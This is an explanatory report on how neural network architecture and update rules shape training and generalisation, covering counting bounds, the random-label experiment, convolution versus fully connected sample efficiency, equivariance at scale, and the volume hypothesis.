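# How neural network architecture shapes training and generalisation, and how update rules can exploit it

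## What are inductive biases, and what would a guarantee promise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is what stays fixed while the weights change: which operations the network performs, in what order, and how they connect. The simplest common architecture, the multilayer perceptron, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and repeats this layer after layer. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, and the set of all functions an architecture can produce is its hypothesis class.

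Training picks one member of the class. It uses a set of examples, such as images with labels, and a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. Training error is the fraction of those examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the same fraction on examples held back from training, and it estimates the true error, the chance of a mistake on a fresh example. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. Nearly all the theory assumes that training examples and fresh examples come independently from the same distribution, so its guarantees don't apply if the distribution changes after training.

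Practitioners mostly find out by trial, rather than by proof, whether a network will train and whether it will then do well on new data. A convergence guarantee is a proof that training reaches a stated goal, such as zero training loss, within a stated number of steps. A generalisation guarantee is a proof that error on new data stays below a stated bound. This report is about how much of either guarantee can come from the choice of architecture.

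### How training moves the weights

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. Gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set and moves every weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − α · (gradient of the average loss at w)

The number α is the step size, or learning rate. Every step requires a full pass through the data, which is wasteful when examples resemble each other. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one, where each step takes ten times as much computation as on the smaller set and is no better. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or a small random batch, and takes many noisy steps that each require little computation.

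The optimiser Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives each weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by α·m/√v, leaving aside two small numerical corrections. If all of a weight's gradients were ten times larger, m and √v would both be ten times larger too, so the step would stay the same. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones, and α roughly caps how far any weight moves in one step.

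### Why a learner needs a bias

There are eight possible inputs made of three binary digits, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them with 0 or 1. A learner that has seen the correct labels of six inputs can rule out all but four labellings, and those four include every possible combination of labels for the other two inputs. If all 256 labellings are equally likely, no method does better than a coin toss on those two.

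The no-free-lunch theorems are general versions of this argument. To do better than chance on unseen inputs, a learner must favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. The theorems don't rule out learning on structured problems, because they average over all labellings, and most of these have no pattern. Almost every long string of labels has no description much shorter than itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the biases of neural networks match that structure well. This is an empirical claim, which mathematics alone can't establish.

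A bound on the generalisation gap alone needs no such claim, because it guarantees less. If the hypothesis class is small and the labels are pure noise, the gap will be small, but the network will be useless because training error and true error will both be high.

### Where the bias comes from

Some of the bias comes from the functions the class excludes. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across an image and applies the same weights at every position. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes it as a multilayer perceptron with most of the weights removed and the rest forced to share values. The layer is equivariant to shifts. If the image moves two pixels to the right, so does the feature map (the grid of filter responses). In general, a map f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, f(Tx) = T′f(x).

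Equivariance that is built into an architecture holds before any training. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes a network for directed graphs whose outputs should only change order when someone renumbers the nodes. On a test graph the discrepancy was exactly 0.0, and the property holds for any weights. However, Wilson notes that sampling artefacts break shift equivariance in real convolutional networks, and that vision transformers can end up more shift-equivariant after training than convolutional networks, even though their architecture permits this property without enforcing it.

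A network's architecture determines which functions it can compute and how many weight settings lead to each one, and these shares can be very unequal. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) gives the usual account, in which the architecture determines the class of functions and the optimiser selects one from it, but this leaves out the unequal shares. For example, take a toy network with two weights, f(x) = a·max(0, wx), on positive inputs. Whenever w is negative, the output is zero, whatever a is. Half of all weight settings therefore compute the zero function, while any particular non-zero slope comes from a vanishingly small share of them. Drawing weights at random would give the zero function half the time, without any optimiser. *Deep lifts* (2026) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues with early evidence, in 2019,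 that uniformly random weights also give a highly non-uniform spread of functions in full-size networks.

The update rule also favours some solutions over others, an effect usually called implicit bias. For example, a linear model with two weights and a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, fits perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent started at zero can only move along the direction (1, 2), and it stops at the weights (1, 2), the exact fit closest to the origin. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point for SGD on linear models in general. Adam equalises the two step sizes, so both weights grow together until they reach (5/3, 5/3). Both models have zero training error. On the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.67, and the data give no reason to prefer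 either.

Ordinary training mixes the effects of the update rule and the map from weights to functions, and separating them requires special experiments.

### Which error does a guarantee control?

Beyond the unavoidable minimum caused by noise in the data, a trained network's error has three parts. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines them as follows.

- Approximation error is the excess error of the best function in the class. It is what the designer loses by choosing this architecture, even with unlimited data and perfect training.
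- Estimation error, which they call statistical error, comes from having a finite sample. They measure it by the largest difference, over the whole class, between average loss on the training set and expected loss on new data.
- Optimisation error is the amount by which the training loss of the network that training delivers exceeds the lowest training loss in the class.

The total excess error is then at most approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error, on average over training sets. The factor of two comes from switching between true and training loss twice, once at the trained network and once at the best function in the class.

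A convergence guarantee controls the optimisation error if it guarantees low training loss. Many theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is near zero. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), reaching such a point also means reaching low training loss, and for strongly convex losses each step of gradient descent shrinks the gap between the training loss and its minimum by a constant factor. Neural network losses are not convex, so the gradient can be zero where the training loss is still high. Kingma and Ba's convergence analysis of Adam assumes convexity, and they state that it does not apply to neural networks.

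A classical generalisation guarantee controls the estimation error. Neither it nor a guarantee about training controls the approximation error. An architecture that could output only constants would be easy to train and have a tiny generalisation gap, but it would approximate most useful functions poorly. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. This trade-off was central to the field for decades, and much of the work on it left out training by treating the optimisation error as zero.

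### Counting hypotheses

The simplest generalisation guarantee needs only a finite class H and a trained network that fits all n training examples. Call a function bad if its true error exceeds ε. A given bad function gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits the data has true error at most

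(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, instead state the same theorem in terms of the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error.

Suppose a class has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, as many as 1,000 one-bit weights could encode. Then ln|H| is about 693. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is (693 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 7%. This guarantee is useful, and it holds for any data distribution and any method of finding the fit. If the network does not fit every example, the corresponding bound in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) includes a square root, and with the same numbers, true error can exceed training error by up to about 19 percentage points.

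A network with a million weights of 16 bits each is small by current standards, but its class can have 2^16,000,000 members. ln|H| is then about 11 million, and with the same 10,000 examples the bound is roughly 1,100. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound gives no information. Getting it below 1 would take more than 11 million training examples, and getting it down to 7% would take about 158 million.

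Classes with real-valued weights are infinite, so theorists replace ln|H| with a measure of flexibility such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. These measures have the same problem for large networks, and a 2016 experiment showed that refining them further would not help.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on it without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was about 86% after training on the true labels and about 10%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. Training on random labels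 took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

Any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples has the same value in both runs. The actual gap in the random-label run is 90 points, so a valid bound must be at least that large and cannot explain the 14-point gap on the true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that counting only the functions SGD actually reaches does not solve this, because SGD reached the random fits too, so the smaller class is still far too flexible.

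The same results also show that two architectures of similar size, both able to fit random labels, can generalise very differently. A multilayer perceptron with 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than Inception, fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy on the true task was 52%, 33 points below Inception's. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to compare architectures, so the exact margin deserves little weight, but the gap is probably too large to attribute to tuning.

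One way to repair the counting argument is to assign each function h a probability P(h) before seeing the data, and replace ln|H| in the bound with ln(1/P(h)). Equal probabilities give back the original bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. If the probabilities are unequal, a function of probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ that fits 10,000 examples gets the 7% bound even if its class has 2^16,000,000 members. A function that fits random labels will almost always have a tiny probability, so its bound will be too loose to be useful, as it should be. Wilson takes this as evidence that the random-label result was never very mysterious, because a flexible class does no harm if it comes with a preference for the right functions. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to distributions over them.

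Sterkenburg and colleagues are unpersuaded by explanations that rest on a preference for simple functions, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The weighted bound is a theorem that holds for every choice of P, but it is small only when P favours functions that fit the data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Both views can be right, because the bound can certify a particular network after training while leaving open why networks learn functions with small bounds.

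### One choice, two guarantees

The choice of architecture might support both guarantees. Architecture excludes some functions and gives others a larger share of the possible weight settings, which affects generalisation. It also determines how the loss responds to each weight, which affects whether training succeeds and how large a step is safe. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2023), a Caltech thesis defended in September 2022, is one example of this approach. It studies which weights will generalise best for a given architecture and training set, and which optimiser should find them, and it derives update rules from the architecture.

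A convergence guarantee and a generalisation guarantee can be combined only if both apply to the same network, and their assumptions may differ. A convergence proof may need a very wide network, or weights that stay close to their starting point, while a generalisation proof may need small weights or a restricted class. Jiao and colleagues present results that bound all three errors in a single argument, but for a purpose-built architecture of parallel subnetworks, trained by a version of gradient descent that keeps the weights inside a prescribed region.

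## How much data does a well-matched architecture save?

A convolutional layer's small sliding filter builds in two assumptions about images: locality (each output depends only on a small patch of the input) and weight sharing (every patch passes through the same weights). Both reduce the number of weights the layer needs. A 32×32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels, so a dense layer, which connects every input to every output, needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights to produce an output of the same size. If each output depends only on a 3×3 patch, the layer needs about 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights, and if all the patches also share their weights, it needs 9.

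The counting bound for finite classes turns these numbers into guarantees. Suppose these are a classifier's only trainable weights and each has 16 bits. With the convolution's nine weights, ln|H| is about 100, and about 1,500 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that a classifier that fits them all has a true error of at most 7%. With the dense layer, the same guarantee requires about 166 million examples. This comparison doesn't prove that convolution saves data, because the dense layer might learn from far fewer examples than its guarantee requires. Proving a saving requires a lower bound, which shows that the dense network must fail with fewer than some number of examples.

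The number of weights is also only part of the difference. In a tutorial collected by Howard and colleagues, Yidi Qi trained a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, each with about 40,000 weights, to predict a property of elliptic curves from a sequence of 1,229 numbers per curve. On 3,468 unseen curves, the convolutional network made about 4 mistakes (99.88% accuracy) and the perceptron about 30 (99.13%). Qi warns that the task is nearly saturated, so the direction of the difference means more than its size.

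### The rotation argument

No useful lower bound on the data that fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons) need can hold for every training algorithm. A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network can, with the unwanted weights at zero and the others at matching values, and an algorithm could in principle find exactly those weights. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, solved this problem by using a symmetry of ordinary training. Their argument has four steps.

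1. Train one fully connected network on inputs x, and a second one on rotated inputs Ux. Here U is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. If the first network's first layer starts with weights W, start the second's with WUᵀ, and make all the other weights equal.
2. The two first layers now give the same outputs, because WUᵀUx = Wx. Everything after the first layer is therefore the same too, including the loss.
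3. The gradient for the second network's first layer is the first network's gradient multiplied by Uᵀ. A step of gradient descent preserves the relation between the two networks, and so does every later step. After training, the second network's prediction on Ux equals the first network's prediction on x.
4. Initial weights often come from a Gaussian distribution that looks the same in every direction, so WUᵀ is exactly as likely a starting point as W. Averaged over random starts, training therefore learns the rotated problem exactly as well as the original.

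The argument holds at any depth and width, and with momentum, learning-rate schedules and a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The rotation replaces each pixel value with a mixture of all of them, rather than turning the picture, so a photograph looks like static after a typical rotation. A fully connected network that learns to recognise cats from some number of photographs would learn equally well from the same photographs after such a rotation. It therefore needs enough examples to learn every rotated version of a task, most of which make no sense as images. This does not apply to a convolutional network, because mixing all the pixels destroys the patches its filters work on.

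Li and colleagues use a simple task to show how rotation symmetry can increase the amount of data a method needs. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1 in a random position, and the label is the sign of that number. A method with the rotation symmetry can only use the inner products between the new input and the training inputs, since these are what rotations leave unchanged. With fewer than d/2 examples, more than half of new inputs have their non-zero entry in a position that never occurred in training. Their inner products with the training inputs are all zero, so the prediction carries no information about the label and is wrong half the time, which makes the overall error at least 1/4. A model that multiplies every position by one shared weight and adds up the results needs only one example to learn the sign of that weight.

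Their main theorem gives a larger gap. The input is 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first d have a larger sum than the squares of the last d. Every rotation-symmetric method needs Ω(d²) examples, meaning at least a constant times d², to get below a certain fixed error, while a two-layer convolutional network needs O(1), a number that does not grow with d.

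The d² comes from counting rotations. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles (three in ordinary space). The rotated versions of the task include a set of roughly C^(d(d−1)/2) labelling rules, for some constant C, any two of which disagree on a noticeable share of inputs. A method that can learn all of these rules must be able to identify which one produced its labels, which takes about d(d − 1)/2 · log₂C bits of information. Each label supplies at most one bit, and the inputs supply none because Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation.

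Li and colleagues also give explicit constants for regression, where the network sees real-valued targets. The targets have the form α₁x₁² + … + α_dx_d², with unknown coefficients. To cut the squared error to a fraction ε of the error from always predicting zero, rotation-symmetric methods need at least d(d + 3)(1 − ε)/2 − 1 examples in the worst case, while a suitable convolutional network needs at most d. With d = 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.5, these bounds are 250,749 and 1,000 examples.

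The theorem does not cover Adam, because Adam's separate step size for each coordinate makes its updates depend on the choice of axes. But Adam still treats all pixels alike, so shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image makes no difference to what a fully connected network learns. Li and colleagues use this weaker symmetry in a task with one-dimensional black images, each containing two white pixels that are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. Often some shuffle leaves every training image unchanged but moves a test image from one class to the other, and a shuffle-symmetric method cannot classify both versions of the test image correctly. Such methods need at least d/10 examples to reach an error of 1/4 on images of d pixels. A convolutional network needs nine examples to reach zero error with 99% probability, whatever the size of the image. The update rule therefore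 affects the size of the saving, and which symmetries it should respect is a separate design choice.

These theorems depend on tasks chosen to suit the convolutional network. Its pooling step, which combines the responses within a block of the input, already groups the numbers in a way that matches the label. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment outside the theorem's assumptions, using real CIFAR-10 images labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger norm. Convolutional networks with 10 hidden channels consistently beat fully connected ones with up to 10,000 hidden units per layer. But the labels were still artificial. Comparing sums of squares doesn't require a network, and the task involves no object whose position in the image can vary.

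### Separating locality from weight sharing

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) designed a task closer to recognising an object. Each input consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern of length one, multiplied by +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to every patch, including the one with the pattern. The learner is not given the pattern or its position in any input.

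They compared three networks, each with one hidden layer of k units. In the fully connected network, every unit receives the whole input. In the locally connected network, each unit receives its own patch and has its own weights. In the convolutional network, each unit also receives its own patch, but all units share one set of weights. The table gives the number of examples needed to reach a fixed squared error, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column assumes σ² = 1 and a 32×32 image cut into 4×4 patches, so k = 64 and d = 16.

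| Network | Weights | Examples needed | For k = 64, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least σ²k²d | 65,536 |
| Locally connected | kd | at least σ²kd, at most σ²k(k + d) | 1,024 to 5,120 |
| Convolutional | d | at most σ²(k + d) | 80 |

Because of the missing constants, the last column shows proportions and not real training-set sizes.

The lower bounds again come from rotations, and each architectural restriction leaves fewer rotations to learn. For the fully connected network, every rotation of the whole input gives an equally hard problem. The pattern can appear in k places, which become k perpendicular directions after a rotation, and knowing one direction barely helps to find the others. Only about n/k of the n examples help to find any one direction, and finding it in a space of kd dimensions takes about σ²kd examples, so n must be about σ²k²d. For the locally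 connected network, only rotations within each patch leave the problem equally hard, so each direction lies in a space of d dimensions and n falls to about σ²kd. For the convolutional network, every patch must rotate in the same way, and all n examples help to find the same d numbers.

To obtain the upper bounds, Lahoti and colleagues analysed two steps of a version of gradient descent that limits the length of the weight vectors. After the first step, the weights point weakly towards the pattern. The activation function sets small values to zero, so this weak alignment is enough for it to remove most patches that contain only noise. The second step then recovers the pattern. Analysing a real training procedure matters because a task can need few examples and still require too much computation for gradient descent to learn it.

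The proven saving in data is a factor of kd/(k + d) from locality and another factor of the same size from weight sharing. Each factor is 12.8 in the example above. The factor is always smaller than both k and d, so the proven saving is small when the patches are very small or there are very few of them. The true saving may be larger, since Lahoti and colleagues attribute the k in k + d to their analysis of gradient descent.

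### What invariance saves

A classifier is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not transform at all. If a classifier labels the eight possible inputs of three binary digits, and shifting the digits in a circle never changes the label, then 001, 010 and 100 must share a label, as must 011, 101 and 110. The labels of 000 and 111 can each be chosen separately. That leaves four labels to choose, so the number of possible labellings falls from 2⁸ = 256 to 2⁴ = 16. A learner with this invariance that has seen the labels of six inputs can infer the other two, unless 000 or 111 is one of the unseen inputs.

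If each input has g different transformed versions, counting itself, the number of free labels falls by a factor of g. ln|H| and the main term in the number of examples that the counting bound requires fall by the same factor. For wrap-around shifts of a 32×32 image, g = 1,024 for almost every image. This is the saving for a learner with no other bias, and it is smaller for one that already tends to give shifted images the same label.

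For squared error, a short argument shows that invariance helps even after training. Take any trained predictor f, and let f̄ be its average over all transformed versions of the input. If the target is invariant and all versions of an input are equally likely, then

error of f = error of f̄ + average of (f − f̄)²

The cross term disappears because f − f̄ averages to zero over the versions of each input, and the error of f̄ is the same for all of them. For example, suppose the target is 1 for both an image and its mirror image, and f predicts 0.6 and 1.2. Its average squared error is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10. The averaged prediction is 0.9, with a squared error of 0.01, and the difference of 0.09 equals the average of (f − f̄)². Averaging therefore lowers the error of any predictor that is not already invariant. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites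 a 2021 proof by Elesedy and Zaidi that equivariant models have a strictly better generalisation error in some settings.

Both conditions matter. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half-turns must get one of them wrong, however much data it is trained on. If all the images in a collection are upright, invariance to rotation saves little data, because the network never has to classify rotated ones.

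### Predicting the images a diffusion model generates

The rates above apply to artificial tasks. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) tests the effect of locality and equivariance more directly, by using them to predict the individual images that trained networks produce.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. At each noise level, a network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image x becomes more probable. For a finite training set, the ideal score has an exact formula:

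s(x) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) · (aφᵢ − x) / (1 − a²)

The φᵢ are the training images, a is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk them, and Wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of φᵢ. Each training image pulls x towards itself in proportion to this probability. The pull of an image gets stronger as x approaches it, until x becomes an exact copy. A network that learned the ideal score perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images, but practical diffusion models generate new ones.

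Kamb and Ganguli derived the best approximation to the ideal score that a network with given restrictions can make. With shift equivariance alone, the formula stays the same but the training set grows to include every shifted copy of every image, so the model can only produce shifted copies. With locality alone, each pixel has its own probabilities Wᵢ, which depend only on the patch around it, so distant parts of the picture can converge to different training images. With both restrictions, each patch can also copy a training patch from a different position. The result is a mosaic of training patches that agree where they overlap. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches. For example, if four regions could each copy any of ten training images independently, there would be 10,000 combinations.

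These formulas need no training. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated only the patch size at each noise level, then compared the predictions with the output of trained convolutional networks given the same starting noise. On four standard collections of small images, the median r² was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching architecture, where 1 is a perfect match. For networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, the median fell to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The theory also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs: in the late stages, each patch depends too little on the rest of the picture.

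Few theories of generalisation predict individual outputs, so this is strong evidence that the two biases determine what small convolutional diffusion models learn. It is weaker evidence about why larger models don't copy their training images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* argues that early stopping mostly explains this, because the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. In its experiments, networks trained for long enough on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images started to copy them. Locality can't have made copying impossible in those networks, although it may still have influenced what they produced before copying began.

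### When the architecture does not match the task

The rotation symmetry that makes fully connected networks need so much data also makes them insensitive to how a problem is oriented. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) describes a task where this helps. The two classes form concentric circles on a plane inside a high-dimensional space, and the remaining dimensions contain only noise. A wide enough multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer learns to separate the circles however the plane is oriented. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network designed for images, seldom generalises when the plane has a random orientation.

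In one comparison, two versions of the task shared the first axis of the plane and differed only in the second. ResNet18 found the circular boundary in one version, but in the other it lowered its training loss by fitting noise in the remaining dimensions and failed on new data.

To explain this, Movahedi and colleagues measure how sensitive a network's output is to each input direction. They average the outer product of the output's gradient with respect to the input, G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ], over random initial weights and inputs. For a multilayer perceptron with ReLUs, G is proportional to the identity matrix, so the untrained network is equally sensitive to all directions. For ResNets, G has low rank, so some directions hardly affect the output. Movahedi and colleagues propose that training changes the network's sensitivity only in directions to which it was sensitive at the start. If an axis of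 the plane lies outside these directions, the network can't learn from it.

A perceptron with one hidden layer provably begins to adapt to the data evenly in all directions, in the limit of large width and input dimension. The hypothesis is that other architectures can adapt only in certain directions throughout training, and experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10 support it. If it is right, a ResNet's insensitivity to some directions does little harm on photographs, whose important variation lies in directions to which the network is sensitive, but a great deal of harm on data without that structure.

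A mismatch can also appear between two tasks that look alike. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) studied small transformers, which use attention to combine the items in a sequence. On some arithmetic tasks, these networks show grokking, meaning they fit the training set early but do well on new examples only after much more training. One such task is addition modulo 113, where the sum wraps around to zero at 113, like hours on a clock. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

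Yildirim changed the architecture so that the vectors passed from layer to layer always had length one and so lay on a sphere. The network could then encode information only in a vector's direction. He also limited the size of the outputs. With these changes, the delay disappeared and training and test accuracy rose together from the start, for both addition and multiplication modulo 113. Transformers that learn modular addition typically represent numbers as angles on a circle, and a circle fits easily on a sphere.

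The same constraint failed on S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the task is to work out the result of two rearrangements done in sequence. The constrained networks fitted the training data perfectly but did not generalise within the training period on any random seed. In S₅ the order of the two rearrangements matters, and networks that solve the task use a different kind of representation, based on subgroups. Yildirim concludes that no single geometric constraint is likely to speed up learning on data as varied as natural language. The evidence comes from small networks and three algebraic tasks, but the S₅ result shows that a constraint can remove the delay on one task without helping on a similar one. All the runs used a fixed 30% of the data, so the experiment measures savings in training time rather than in the number of examples needed.

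Yildirim removed the delay on addition in a second way, by replacing learned attention with a plain average over the items in the sequence. This suits addition because a + b = b + a. A network that ignored order completely could not represent S₅, because doing two rearrangements in the opposite order usually gives a different result. That mismatch is an approximation error, which more data and longer training cannot remove.

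### Does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

An ordinary network can also learn a symmetry from data, usually by training on randomly transformed copies of the examples, which is called data augmentation. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that as computing power grows, general-purpose methods eventually outperform AI systems with built-in knowledge. Applied to architecture, this suggests that built-in symmetry should matter less with scale. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) gave this view some support, finding that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does.

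In 2024, Brehmer and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects. Rotating, reflecting or moving the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, doesn't change the laws of motion. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one, which has this symmetry built in, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's loss was about half the standard one's at every budget. Both losses fell as a power of the compute C, with fitted curves of 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. According to these curves, the standard transformer needs about 12 times as much compute to match an equivariant network trained with 10¹⁸ operations.

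Two details make this result less decisive. The fitted advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, although the uncertainty is wide enough that it could be constant. More importantly, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations. Two of their models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel most of the saving in practice.

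With compute fixed, the equivariant network's lead over the plain transformer was much larger when there were few distinct training examples. Data augmentation closed this gap when training passed over the data thousands of times, but made no difference with only one pass.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) later found that the advantage grows with scale. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, they trained four networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. All four networks pass messages between nearby atoms. The table shows the factor by which data or compute must grow to halve the error, calculated from their fitted exponents. The data column assumes that the model is large enough not to limit accuracy.

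| Network | Geometric information it uses | Data to halve the error | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, no rotation symmetry | 9.4× | 132× |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 5.9× | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 4.0× | 15× |
| eSEN | higher-order features that rotate with the molecule | 2.5× | 5.6× |

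If these trends continue, the gap between the first and last rows will grow without limit. The ordering also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time, which answers the main objection to the 2024 result. Augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting when 1% of the data was repeated 100 times, but the error still fell at the original slow rate. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve the rate per unit of compute either.

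However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that do not change under rotation, yet it improves faster than EGNN, whose features include rotating vectors. GemNet-OC also takes in more atoms at a time. Raising the order of the geometric features in eSEN made it improve faster too, although every version of eSEN is equivariant. Richer features therefore probably explain part of the trend. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also describe their experiments as academic in scale. Their unconstrained network was not a transformer, because the standard transformers they tried became unstable as they grew.

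That last point matters because the designers who have dropped built-in symmetry mostly use transformers. The best-known case is the protein-structure system AlphaFold 3, which doesn't use the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later systems for molecules and materials that also lack built-in symmetry, because augmentation gave similar performance with simpler code and less computation. It also notes that these systems deal with only a few kinds of symmetry, including ones that transformers learn efficiently. These examples don't show how the same systems would have scaled with the symmetry built in, since designers can choose a design because it is easier to build and runs faster.

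The two sides have therefore not yet tested the same thing. Brehmer and colleagues compared similar transformers but counted idealised operations, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time but used no transformers. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons of augmentation and built-in symmetry, and warns that a network whose error falls faster with scale may not be more accurate on a small dataset. Until such comparisons exist at large scale, the case for built-in symmetry is best supported for tasks with an exact, known symmetry and few distinct examples, where the alternative is to pass over augmented data thousands of times.

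## Does the architecture alone make networks that fit the data generalise?

A well-matched architecture can still compute a vast number of functions that fit the training set but fail on new data. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit random labels, so they could compute many such functions, yet training on the true labels avoided them. Either the architecture makes these functions rare among those that fit the training set, or the update rule steers training away from them. One way to find out is to choose networks that fit the training set without using the update rule, then test them on new data.

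Guess and Check draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, for example uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network interpolates the training data, meaning it labels every training example correctly. The chance of ending up in any region of interpolating weights is proportional to the region's volume. The procedure uses no gradients and follows no path from a starting point, so any preference among interpolating networks must come from the map from weights to functions and the distribution of the weights.

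In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this procedure to argue for the volume hypothesis, which is that among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't. If this is true, good generalisation doesn't require any special property of SGD, because almost any method that fits the data will probably find weights that generalise well.

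Some authors use the same name for a claim about single basins, the connected regions of low training loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a basin twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, so training is more likely to land in it. The theorems and experiments below instead concern total volume, which can be large even when it is made up of many small basins.

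If Guess and Check drew functions uniformly instead of drawing weights, it would do no better than chance on unseen inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the no-free-lunch argument applies to such a draw. The volume hypothesis therefore depends on many more weight settings producing some functions than others.

### Random weights favour simple functions

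A tiny network shows how this happens. Let f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x) on positive inputs, where each of the four weights is −1, 0 or 1. Each of the 81 settings of the weights gives a straight line through the origin. The slope is 0 in 51 settings, 1 in 14 and 2 in only one. Slope 1 has more settings than slope 2 because it needs fewer hidden units. A slope of 2 needs both units, so all four weights must be 1. A slope of 1 can come from either unit alone, and the other contributes nothing in seven of its nine settings.

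The imbalance that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in full-size networks also favours simple functions. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the probability that random weights give a particular function varies by orders of magnitude, and both theory and experiments suggest that it falls exponentially as the function's description gets longer. If every extra bit of description halved the probability, a function needing 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely.

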